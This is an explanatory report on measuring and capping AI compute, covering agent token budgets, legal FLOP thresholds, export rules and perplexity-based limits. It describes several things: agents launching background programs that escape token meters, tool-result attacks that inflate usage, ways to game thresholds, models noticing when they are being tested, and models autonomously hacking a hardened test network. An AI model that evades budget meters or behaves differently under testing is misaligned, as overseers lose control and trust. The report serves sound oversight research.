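The experiment by Sonthalia and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. They gave agents based on ten models three repetitive jobs, each with 2.6 million to 5.6 million items. One job was to judge how relevant products were to shoppers' searches. Asking the model about every item separately would have used far more than the budget of 5 million weighted tokens. But each agent also had ten hours' use of a sandbox with an Nvidia A100 chip, where it could train a small model or write a program to do the job.

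Claude Opus 5 did the shopping job at an average reported cost of $26.28. Asking it about all 2.62 million items would have cost an estimated $17,273. The cheaper solution scored about 82 per cent as high as Opus 5 did when it answered a sample of questions one by one. Most agents did worse, and 48 of the 60 runs scored clearly below what their own model achieved when answering one by one.

The agents' programs almost never called the large model while processing the items, so the token count stopped rising while the work continued. An agent can start such a program with a single tool call. An A100 running at peak speed can perform about 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP in ten hours, and none of these would appear in a count of the agent's tokens.

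Chen and colleagues deal with this problem by having their gateway limit the number of tool calls, how long each call can take and the size of its result. The gateway counts no tokens for the call itself. The time limit stops a tool that takes too long to reply, but a tool can also start a job in the background and reply immediately. To stop that job, the sandbox would need its own limit on how long programs can run.

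The limit on result size is useful because a tool's reply becomes input for the model, often at every later step. In tests of an agent without the gateway, Chen and colleagues added repetitive text to one tool result per task. The agent used an average of 285,500 tokens per task with 64 kilobytes of extra text and 912,800 with 512 kilobytes. A single call can use up most of a token budget even if the tool does almost nothing.

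### How agents overrun their budgets

Companies that pay for tokens already have good reasons to limit their agents, so their experience shows how well software limits work when the operator wants them to work. Khan searched public discussions of software faults on GitHub and found 63 confirmed cases, across 21 software projects, in which an agent had used more than its user intended between 2023 and 2026. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, spent $235 in four days, and a user of another product lost about $2,150.

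Khan chose the projects partly because they had reported such problems, so the catalogue can't show how often agents overrun their budgets. It does show that the same kinds of failure recur in software by different developers. Together with 47 related entries, such as requests for a budget feature that didn't exist, Khan sorted the cases by cause:

| Cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| Repeated retries | 27 |
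| Missing or wrong cost reports | 22 |
| Growing conversation history | 13 |
| Growing stored data | 13 |
| No budget feature | 12 |
| Work delegated to several agents | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently ignored | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

The numbers for each cause are rough, because a second person who sorted the entries independently agreed only moderately with the first (0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The two agreed much more, at 0.84, on whether an entry was a fault, a request for a new feature or an admission by the software's developers.

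Khan also tested several kinds of limit on an agent stuck in a retry loop with a budget of about half a cent. Some popular agent programs limit only the number of steps or calls. Because the price of a call varies, spending under these limits reached up to 1,395 per cent of the budget. Programs that added up the actual cost did better, but they checked it only after each call, so one call still went over the limit.

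Delegation causes a different error. Suppose an agent has 100 tokens left and two sub-agents check the budget at once. Each finds 100 tokens available and uses 80, so together they use 160. In Khan's test, a program with this flaw exceeded its budget in all 30 runs, while programs that made the sub-agents take turns never did. Khan's own software, written in Rust, treats the budget as an object that a program can divide but not copy. If a programmer tries to give the same budget to two sub-agents, the program won't compile.

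This protects against careless programmers, but it can't protect a regulator from a developer who deliberately removes the budget from the code or a provider that reports usage incorrectly. Khan acknowledges that the method relies on the provider's figures, which may be incomplete, for example when a user cancels an answer halfway through.

### Checking after each call

Ye and Tan (2026) explain in *Agent Contracts* why so many programs check token counts too late. The number of tokens in an answer is unknown until the model finishes writing it, and even services that send the answer word by word usually report the total only at the end. A program that relies on this total can stop the next call but not the current one.

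Ye and Tan propose a "contract" for each agent that specifies what the agent should produce, which tools it may use, how much it may consume, how long it may take and when it must stop. The contract can set separate limits on tokens, calls, web searches, computing time and money. To enforce it, the software reports the remaining budget to the model, which may not change the model's behavior, and halts the agent between steps once the agent has reached a limit.

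They ran four experiments:

| Experiment | Set-up | Result with contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Two agents write and check code for 70 problems | 90 per cent fewer tokens; 53 per cent solved, compared with 60 per cent without |
| Research | Three agents share a budget on 50 topics | The agents' allowances never added up to more than the total |
| Logic puzzles | 50 puzzles with three levels of effort | 70 per cent solved at the lowest level, 86 per cent at the highest |
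| Crisis messages | One agent writes messages for 24 emergencies | 23 per cent fewer tokens at similar quality |

The limit of 50,000 tokens can't have caused the 90 per cent saving in the programming experiment. The agents with contracts used 3,461 tokens on average, and given the variance that Ye and Tan report, none of the 70 runs can have come near the limit. These agents also had a limit of three rounds of revision instead of six, a limit on model calls, and regular messages about their remaining budget. Some combination of these must have produced the saving.

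In the research experiment, the software checked token use between steps. One agent had a budget of 40,000 tokens, and the software halted it after it had used 56,000. Ye and Tan count this as a success, since the agent would otherwise have continued. They also report no violations of the shared budget, but that result concerns the allowances the software handed out, not the tokens the agents then used. Under a legal cap of 40,000 tokens, this agent would have exceeded the limit by 40 per cent before the software stopped it.

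The overrun can't be larger than the largest single step, so it matters less for a big budget. An overrun of 16,000 tokens is 40 per cent of a 40,000-token budget but 0.16 per cent of a 10-million-token one. A regulator could allow for it by stopping the agent a little below the legal limit.

### Reserving before each call

Chen and colleagues avoid the overrun by reserving the most tokens each call could use. Before the gateway forwards a request, it counts the input tokens, adds the maximum allowed for the answer, and sets the total aside from the budget. When the answer arrives, the gateway deducts the tokens used and returns the rest to the budget.

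Suppose an agent with 10,000 tokens left tries to send 6,000 tokens to a model that may write up to 5,000 in reply. The gateway blocks the call because it could use 11,000. The reply might have needed only 500, so the agent may have to stop with 10,000 tokens unused. But the total can't exceed the limit, provided that the gateway counts the input correctly and the model's server enforces the maximum reply length. Khan reports that some services don't count hidden reasoning towards that maximum, which would break the guarantee.

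The gateway also has to prevent an agent from getting a new budget by restarting. Each part of a task receives tokens only once, even if the agent restarts or changes its plan. All parts of the task share a small reserve for resuming work after an interruption, and this reserve cannot be refilled.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on customer-service tasks such as changing a flight, with two models. In normal use it made little difference. With one model, agents completed 76 per cent of the tasks with or without the system and used 0.2 per cent more tokens with it. They then attacked the agents through the tools, using the same model:

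| Attack, at its strongest | Tokens per task without the system | Tokens per task with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One very long tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 76.9 per cent |
| Several long results that stay in the conversation | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5 per cent |
| Repeated false error messages | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1 per cent |

Strict limits prevent agents from completing some tasks. Under the strongest version of the attack with several long results, agents with the system completed 43 per cent of their tasks, compared with 57 per cent without it. The reserve for interrupted work prevented much greater losses. Across all the attacks with a single long result, agents completed 64 per cent of their tasks with the reserve and 23 per cent without it. A cap that stopped an agent at its limit would probably waste many of the tokens the agent had already used.

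The guarantee depends on who might cheat. Chen and colleagues assume that attackers can change what the tools return but can't tamper with the gateway, its records or the servers that run the model. That assumption is reasonable for a company defending itself against outsiders. But under a legal cap, the company itself might want to exceed the limit, and it controls all three. The gateway would then have to run in a TEE, and the servers would have to reject any request that hadn't come through the gateway.

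## What a cap permits in each unit

Even if a gateway enforces a token limit exactly, the limit allows very different amounts of computation, because a large model may need a hundred times as many operations per token as a small one. A cap in any other unit similarly leaves something unrestricted. Lawmakers have mostly chosen to count operations, but they don't all count the same ones.

### Training thresholds in law

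Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would reach this total in about 29 days.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate the total. As a general rule, developers should count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

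| Work | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private training data with another model, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merged into this one | Yes |
| Generating training data that is open to the public | No |
| Training a "parent" model whose abilities the developer transfers to this one | No |
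| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Evaluations, and experiments whose results the developer discards | No |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No |

A chip's counters would not produce this total, because they include recomputed operations, which the Commission leaves out. Full recomputation adds a third to the chip's count, so the counters could show 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for a model just below the threshold. If a regulator capped executed operations at the threshold, the chips would stop this lawful run about three-quarters of the way through.

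Petrie and Aarne propose a log that follows operations from chip to chip. It includes the parent model's training, which the Commission's guidelines leave out, but misses failed attempts to generate training examples, which the guidelines include. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts under the guidelines.

Developers may estimate the total from the model's design or from the number of chips and their running time, and the estimate should be accurate to within 30 per cent. The European Commission gives the example of a model that took 370,000 H100-hours. It assumes a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and 50 per cent utilisation, which gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the true utilisation was 35 per cent, the total would be 4.6 × 10^23, so an error in the utilisation figure alone could use up the 30 per cent margin. Since August 2026 the Commission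 has had the power to demand information and impose fines, but the developer still makes the estimate.

The 10^25 threshold may change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it in the following months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26.

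President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53, which the governor signed that September, uses the same number and wording. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes operations used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations would exceed the threshold if its developer later added 6 × 10^24.

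Adding "integer or" before "floating-point operations" extends a FLOP limit to integer arithmetic. The EU threshold mentions only floating-point operations. The Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision, but it is unclear whether this includes integer operations.

Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in pre-training, the main training run. They argue that the known relationship between compute and performance concerns pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent to the compute, and that other companies may fine-tune the same model many times. The 1 per cent figure dates from 2024, and developers have since used much more compute for reinforcement learning, so the case for excluding later training is now weaker. Neither the EU nor California counts the operations that a finished model uses to answer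 questions.

### The export-control measure

US export controls use total processing performance (TPP), which describes a chip instead of a training run. TPP is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If a chip supports several formats, the highest result counts.

For many chips, multiplying by bit length cancels out the speed advantage of small formats. A B200 performs 2,250 trillion operations per second in FP16, 4,500 trillion in FP8 and 9,000 trillion in FP4, so its TPP is 36,000 in all three. The B300 is an exception, with a TPP of 56,000 in FP4 but only 36,000 in FP8.

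The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets thresholds for both TPP and memory bandwidth. The bureau previously presumed that it would refuse exports of advanced chips to China. It now considers applications case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, meets both conditions.

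The exporter reports these figures, and an independent American laboratory must test a representative sample of each batch before export. None of the training thresholds has such a test. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed without knowing its intended use, but nobody can measure a training run in advance.

The US government replaced such a unit in 2006, when it stopped rating computers in millions of theoretical operations per second. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) reports that the old formula gave similar ratings to cheap, widely available machines and to specialised high-performance computers. The new formula counts only floating-point operations of 64 bits or more. It would be a poor guide to AI chips, because the B300 is about a thirtieth as fast as the B200 in FP64 but at least as fast in the formats that AI uses.

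### Aguirre's two limits

In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes separate caps on training and inference, for example 10^27 FLOP in total for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for inference. About 101,000 H100s running at peak FP16 speed would reach the inference cap.

Applying either limit requires deciding which operations belong to a model. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define a "compute causal graph" for each of a model's outputs, which contains the computations that could have changed that output. The graph resembles Petrie and Aarne's log. Under this definition, two copies of a model would have separate inference totals if they answered unrelated questions, but would have to share one if they exchanged results.

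Aguirre also describes "attested training", in which the training process produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of compute used to train a model. No current chip can produce cryptographic proof of the amount of compute.

### One budget in every unit

A budget of 10^21 FLOP is a thousandth of the draft treaty's training cap and a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold. We can convert it into the other units, but each conversion needs an assumption:

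| Unit | Equivalent of 10^21 FLOP | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 281, or 11.7 days on one H100 | FP16 at peak speed |
| Chip-hours | 702, or 29 days on one H100 | FP16 at 40 per cent utilisation |
| Clock cycles | 4.6 × 10^15 | The same 29 days, counted on the matrix units' clock |
| Energy | 490 kilowatt-hours | The same 29 days at the H100's rated 700 watts |
| Tokens | 7.1 billion | A dense model with 70 billion parameters |
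| Tokens | 71 billion | A dense model with 7 billion parameters |
| Tool calls | 3.6 million | The larger model, using 2,000 tokens per call |

In a dense model, every token uses all the parameters. At two operations per parameter, and leaving out attention, the larger model needs 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so 10^21 FLOP is enough for 7.14 billion tokens.

A regulator who chose one of these equivalents as the cap would in effect fix its assumption at the time of writing. The developer could then change the assumption. If the cap were 7.14 billion tokens, for instance, the number of operations would depend on how the developer used them:

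| Use of 7.14 billion tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Inference on a dense model with 7 billion parameters | 1.0 × 10^20 |
| Inference on a mixture-of-experts model, 10 billion of its 200 billion parameters active | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| Inference on a dense model with 70 billion parameters | 1.0 × 10^21 |
| Training the same 70-billion-parameter model | 3.0 × 10^21 |
| Inference on it with 512,000 tokens of context | About 6 × 10^21 |
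| Inference on a dense model with 700 billion parameters | 1.0 × 10^22 |

The same token cap thus allows a hundred times as much computation in the last case as in the first. Reusing cached input would widen the range further.

The compute per tool call varies even more, because both the model and the length of a call can change. With 200 tokens per call on the 7-billion-parameter model, 3.57 million calls would take 10^19 FLOP. With 200,000 tokens per call on the 70-billion-parameter model, the same number of calls would take 10^23 FLOP, or 10,000 times as much. Neither figure includes the compute used to run the tools.

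### What each unit rewards

A developer who reaches a cap will look for ways to do more within it. If the cap is in chip-hours, the developer can use faster chips or smaller number formats. At peak speed, the 281 chip-hours in the budget would allow:

| Chip and format | FLOP in 281 chip-hours |
|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 1.0 × 10^21 |
| H100, FP8 | 2.0 × 10^21 |
| B200, FP16 | 2.3 × 10^21 |
| B200, FP4 | 9.1 × 10^21 |
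| Rubin, FP4 | 3.5 × 10^22 |

Not every job works in FP4, but a developer who could use it on Rubin chips would get 35 times the operations the regulator intended. A limit on wall-clock time is weaker still, because the developer can add chips. At peak speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 11.7 days.

Under an energy cap, developers also gain by using smaller number formats and newer chips. At the lowest and highest energy per operation that Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured on an A100, 10^21 operations would take about 220 and 5,400 kilowatt-hours, respectively. If the meter covers the whole building, more efficient cooling also leaves more of the energy for the chips.

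If a FLOP cap counts all formats equally, a developer who switches to a smaller format or a faster chip finishes sooner but gets no extra operations. Such a cap may favour larger formats, since a more precise operation counts the same. A cap that weighted operations by their bits, as TPP does, would allow four times as many operations in FP4 as in FP16. Whether this is a fair exchange depends on how much the lower precision reduces a model's quality.

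Under a FLOP cap, developers gain most by using better algorithms or data to get more from each operation, or by moving work into categories that don't count. The EU's exceptions show how the second could happen. A developer might use 7 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and 4 × 10^24 to generate its training data. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 if the data stays private, but only 7 × 10^24 under a literal reading of the guidelines if the developer publishes it.

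Distillation, which transfers one model's abilities to another, can similarly reduce the compute that counts toward the threshold. A developer could train a parent model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and use another 3 × 10^24 to generate its answers and train a second model on them. The second model would have taken 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but both models would stay below the threshold because the parent's training compute doesn't count toward the second. The Commission has a practical reason for this exception, since a developer who uses another company's model may not know how much compute went into it. But the exception also applies when the same developer trains both.

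A token cap favours larger models. A 70-billion-parameter model writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning performs about as many operations as a dense 700-billion-parameter model writing 1,000 tokens, but the larger model uses a tenth as much of a token budget. Using longer tokens, or having ordinary programs do most of the work, would also save tokens. A cap on tool calls encourages putting more into each call.

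Developers already want faster chips and smaller formats because these save money, so a regulator who sets a time or energy cap should expect developers to use both as far as they can. Larger models cost more to run, so a token cap would probably push developers towards them only where the cap is tight and the work is valuable enough to cover the cost.

### Totals and rates

A cap on total FLOP limits how much work a system can do but not how quickly. One H100 needs at least 11.7 days to perform 10^21 FLOP in FP16, while a cluster running at Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would take ten seconds. A cap on the total therefore gives little protection against an AI system that could act faster than people can respond.

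A rate limit has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't limit the total computation a system performs over time. A system that ran at 10^20 FLOP/s for a year would perform 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP, about three times Aguirre's limit for training. But a rate is easier to check, since an inspector can count the chips and needs no record of their past work.

A rate limit also needs an averaging period. If the regulator averages over a day, a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s becomes a daily total of 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and an operator with 24 times as many chips as that rate requires could use it all in one hour. The licence that Chandra and colleagues propose works the same way, giving an agent a fixed budget for each period. A shorter period would restrict bursts more.

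A limit on training alone leaves out what may be most of a model's computation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that a widely used system can use several orders of magnitude more compute for inference than for training. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, so inference compute equals training compute once the model has processed about three times as many tokens in use as it did in training. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is about 45 trillion tokens, which would take about 17.5 hours at 10^20 FLOP/s.

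### Chips, models and developers

Every cap must also specify what it applies to. A cap on each chip is the easiest to enforce, since a chip only has to count its own work, but the total compute allowed then depends on the number of chips. If each of 1,000 chips may perform 10^21 FLOP, together they can reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold at which the draft treaty bans training.

The export rule has the same gap, because TPP limits the speed of each chip but not how many chips a buyer may have. The Bureau of Industry and Security partly fills this gap by limiting shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. If those customers received a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China and Macau. At peak FP16 speed, these would perform about 4.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s. The allowance would grow with American sales.

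A cap on each model matches the training thresholds more closely, but somebody has to assign operations to models and decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, under the EU's test, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out the original training compute of a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

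This test exempts companies that make small changes, even though those changes can add up. Three companies could modify a model in turn, each using 30 per cent of the original compute. The final model would have taken 1.9 times as much compute as the original, but no company would have passed the one-third threshold. A per-model cap also doesn't limit how many models a developer trains.

A cap on each developer would cover all its models together, although the developer might respond by setting up several companies. None of the laws described here limits a developer's total compute. SB 53 does have rules that depend on a developer's size, measured in money.

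### Combining units

SB 53 applies its main disclosure duties only to "large frontier developers". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), these are developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A company with revenue of $400 million would not have these duties even if it trained a model with 10^27 operations.

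An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set thresholds in both operations and cost. The California State Assembly's summary defines a covered model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute at average cloud prices. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10^26 FP16 operations take about 70 million H100-hours, so the bill would have covered a model of that size only if an H100-hour cost more than about $1.42. As prices fell, the bill would have exempted larger and larger models.

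Order 14110 combined two units by requiring reports on computing clusters with both more than 10^20 operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second. The second condition excluded collections of chips too poorly connected to train a large model together. It also let operators avoid reporting by using a slightly slower network. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider network and memory speed useful for secondary checks but too complex and variable to trigger a pause in AI development.

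In all three cases, a developer or operator has to exceed both limits before the rule applies, so adding a unit makes the rule narrower. If a cap instead stops work at whichever limit comes first, adding a unit makes it more restrictive. For example, a regulator could limit an agent to 10^21 FLOP and 7.14 billion tokens. The FLOP limit would stop the agent after 714 million tokens if the operator switched to the 700-billion-parameter model, and the token limit would stop it after 10^20 FLOP if the operator switched to the 7-billion-parameter model.

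The 2026 export rule works in this stricter way, because a chip qualifies for the easier review only if it is below both limits. Memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can generate text, because the chip has to read all of a dense model's parameters for each new token. At two bytes per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, which a chip with a bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second could read about 46 times a second. Without techniques that produce several tokens at once, the chip could generate at most about 46 tokens per second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic was.

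Each additional limit needs its own meter, though, and an honest user may run out of one allowance while most of another is still unused. A second unit also adds little if the operator can falsify its count. A regulator might therefore start with the units that are easiest to check and add others where developers are likely to exploit the gaps:

| Unit | Where somebody counts it | Can a device attest to it today? | What a cap limits | What can still vary |
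|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model FLOP | In a calculation from the model's design and data | A protected program can sign its calculation | The arithmetic that declared work requires | Undeclared work, and results per operation |
| Hardware FLOP | On the chip | No, the counters are off in confidential mode | Operations the chip executes | Algorithms, data quality and, if all formats count equally, precision |
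| TPP | In a calculation from the chip's peak speed, which a laboratory can test | Only the chip's identity | The speed of one chip | Number of chips and hours of use |
| Wall-clock time | On a clock the verifier trusts | A protected program can sign a duration, but needs a reliable clock | How long a job lasts | Number and speed of chips |
| Chip-hours | In a cloud company's records | No | Chips multiplied by time | Chip speed, number format and utilisation |
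| Clock cycles | On the chip | No, the GPU's report contains no cycle count | The most operations one chip can perform | Operations per cycle, up to the chip's maximum |
| Energy | At a power meter | No, but an inspector can seal and read a separate meter | Electricity use | Operations per joule |
| Tokens | In software on the CPU | A protected program can sign a count of the tokens it handles | Text that passes through the model | Model size, context length and work outside the model |
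| Tool calls | In the agent program, a gateway or a sandbox | A protected program can sign a count of the calls it handles | Requests to outside software | What each request sets in motion |

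## From resource use to harm

A government that caps an AI system's operations or tokens usually wants to prevent harm, such as a cyberattack or a blackout. Computation gives a model its capabilities, a person or an agent uses them to act, and the action may then cause harm. At each step, the same amount of computation can lead to very different results.

### Attested facts and findings of harm

Chandra and colleagues allow for this gap in their licensing scheme. After an agent has run, a verifier produces a report in two parts. The first contains facts a device can attest, namely which model ran, how much compute it used, whether it stayed in its sandbox and whether it called only approved tools. The second states whether the agent harmed anyone. Hardware can't determine that, so the scheme relies on an audit, a trusted outside source or a court-like process.

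Suppose an agent that schedules a city's water pumps uses 40 million tokens in a month, all inside its sandbox, and one district loses water for six hours. The signed record of the agent's usage could look the same as in a month without an outage. Somebody still has to find out whether the agent caused the outage and who suffered from it.

In the scheme, the company that runs the agent first puts up a bond. A finding of harm starts as a claim that others can challenge and then appeal to a slower, more trusted process. If the finding survives, the company loses the bond, and the money goes only to people whom the agent harmed and who had paid to oppose it in that period. A resident who lost her water but didn't take part in the vote would get nothing from the bond.

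If the device attests that the agent stayed within its authorised conditions, that also limits the company's liability to the amount of the bond. If the bond were $1 million and the agent did $10 million of damage within its budget, the company would owe only $1 million. The size of the bond therefore matters at least as much as the accuracy of the meter.

Deciding whether an agent may run, and with what budget, doesn't require a finding of harm. But Chandra and colleagues base the budget's ceiling on safety evaluations, so someone has to judge what the agent could do before anyone can choose a safe number of FLOP or tokens.

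### Agents that a budget can govern

Chandra and colleagues recognise that their scheme suits only some agents. A suitable agent affects people whom the authority can identify, who have the standing to authorise it, and who disagree about whether it should run. The agent operates repeatedly, needs compute to do so, and has important but reversible effects. Somebody must also be able to establish afterwards what happened.

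| Agent | Their rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allocates a city's or power grid's resources | Strong | Meets all the main criteria |
| Manages shared scientific computing | Strong | Meets most criteria, though few people may object to it |
| Moderates an online community | Medium | Nobody can easily attest whether its decisions were right |
| General-purpose chatbot | Poor | No defined community, and harm doesn't depend on metered compute |
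| Personal assistant | Poor | Only one person to decide |
| Controls weapons | Poor | Irreversible effects |

The scheme works when an outcome is easy to check, such as whether the power stayed on or whether a fund lost money. Chandra and colleagues consider it unsuitable when harm is diffuse, delayed or contested.

One criterion is described in two ways, as operation that scales with compute and as impact that scales with compute. The first is easy to meet, because almost any agent stops when its compute runs out. The second is much stricter, because an agent's harm need not grow with its budget. A grid agent could cut off a district with one wrong instruction, using very few tokens. A budget could still prevent later mistakes by stopping the agent. It is also debatable whether a power cut is reversible, since restoring the supply doesn't help someone whose medical equipment failed in the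 meantime.

### How much capability compute buys

A training cap relies on the relationship between compute and capability, which changes as developers find better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the operations.

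If that pace continued, a capability that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.7 × 10^23 in a year and 2.8 × 10^22 in two. After about two years and seven months, it would fall below the draft treaty's approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Even if every chip counted its operations perfectly, a cap fixed at 10^24 FLOP would allow increasingly capable models.

By the same rough calculation, halving the permitted compute would delay a developer by about four and a half months of algorithmic progress, and cutting it to a tenth would delay them by about 15 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly argues that American developers that gave up a large share of their compute would lose less ground than one might expect, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute. But researchers also use compute to test new algorithms, so a cap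 that covered their experiments might slow algorithmic progress too.

AI models can advance the frontier of capability while staying below a legal compute threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, states in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. California's SB 53 uses 10^26 as its threshold, so a filter that looked at each model separately would have missed most of these models. It could still have caught Anthropic as a developer if any one of its models exceeded the threshold.

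People outside the company had assumed much higher figures. Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had objected that a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would burden smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put the threshold about 100 times below the level of leading models, which would be roughly 10^27 FLOP. For most of the year's Claude models, the gap is less than a factor of ten. Errors this large are a good reason to measure training compute instead of guessing it, but they also mean that low measured compute is only weak evidence that a model is less capable.

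### A limit on perplexity

A regulator could instead measure the trained model. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggests basing common limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

To calculate perplexity, the tester gives the model a text that was not in its training data and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For n tokens with probabilities p1 to pn, the calculation is:

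log-perplexity = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pn) ÷ n

A lower value means better predictions. OpenAI published values measured on its own internal code. The middle column below converts them into a typical probability (the geometric mean), assuming natural logarithms:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37 per cent | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
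| 0.91 | 40 per cent | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47 per cent | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50 per cent | Further major capabilities that he can't yet name |

Unlike an operation count, perplexity reflects improvements in algorithms and training text. The score is a defined calculation, so a protected program could run the test and sign the result. But developers use different test texts and tokenizers, which makes their scores hard to compare. A shared limit would need a test text that no developer had trained on and a score measured per character, or per some other unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

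Kaplan welcomes the publication of these figures but has three objections to using them for a limit. The first is that perplexity, which he calls pretraining loss, measures only pre-training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, and this can greatly improve the model without changing its loss. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, which uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines the results of many tests:

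| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

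Kaplan's second objection is that developers could cheat. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, he argues that a developer could change the training method so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. The developer would give up almost nothing by doing this, whereas cheating on a FLOP count by training less would leave it with a weaker model.

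Third, a limit on pre-training could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong aims. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Larger pretrained models did better in the company's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where a lower score is better. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that the models have also become more aware of when somebody is testing them, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

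Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses gains from reasoning, so he and Kaplan disagree mainly about whether a limit that misses those gains would be useful. A cap needs an upper bound on capability, and Kaplan argues that loss gives only a lower bound. He would also track a model's capabilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, with outside auditors inside the companies.

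His objections apply less to a FLOP cap that covers every stage of training. Operations used for reinforcement learning would count towards the same total, so a developer would gain no allowance by moving work out of pre-training. But a cap that counted only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler recommend for thresholds, would miss later improvements, as perplexity does. They cite estimates that these improvements can be worth a five- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the upper end, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 2 × 10^25.

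### The Zero Energy test

Tests of dangerous capabilities come closer to harm than a compute count does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test how well models can hack. It has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help, while an older one never did. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the numbers of runs, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the typical time and cost:

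| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

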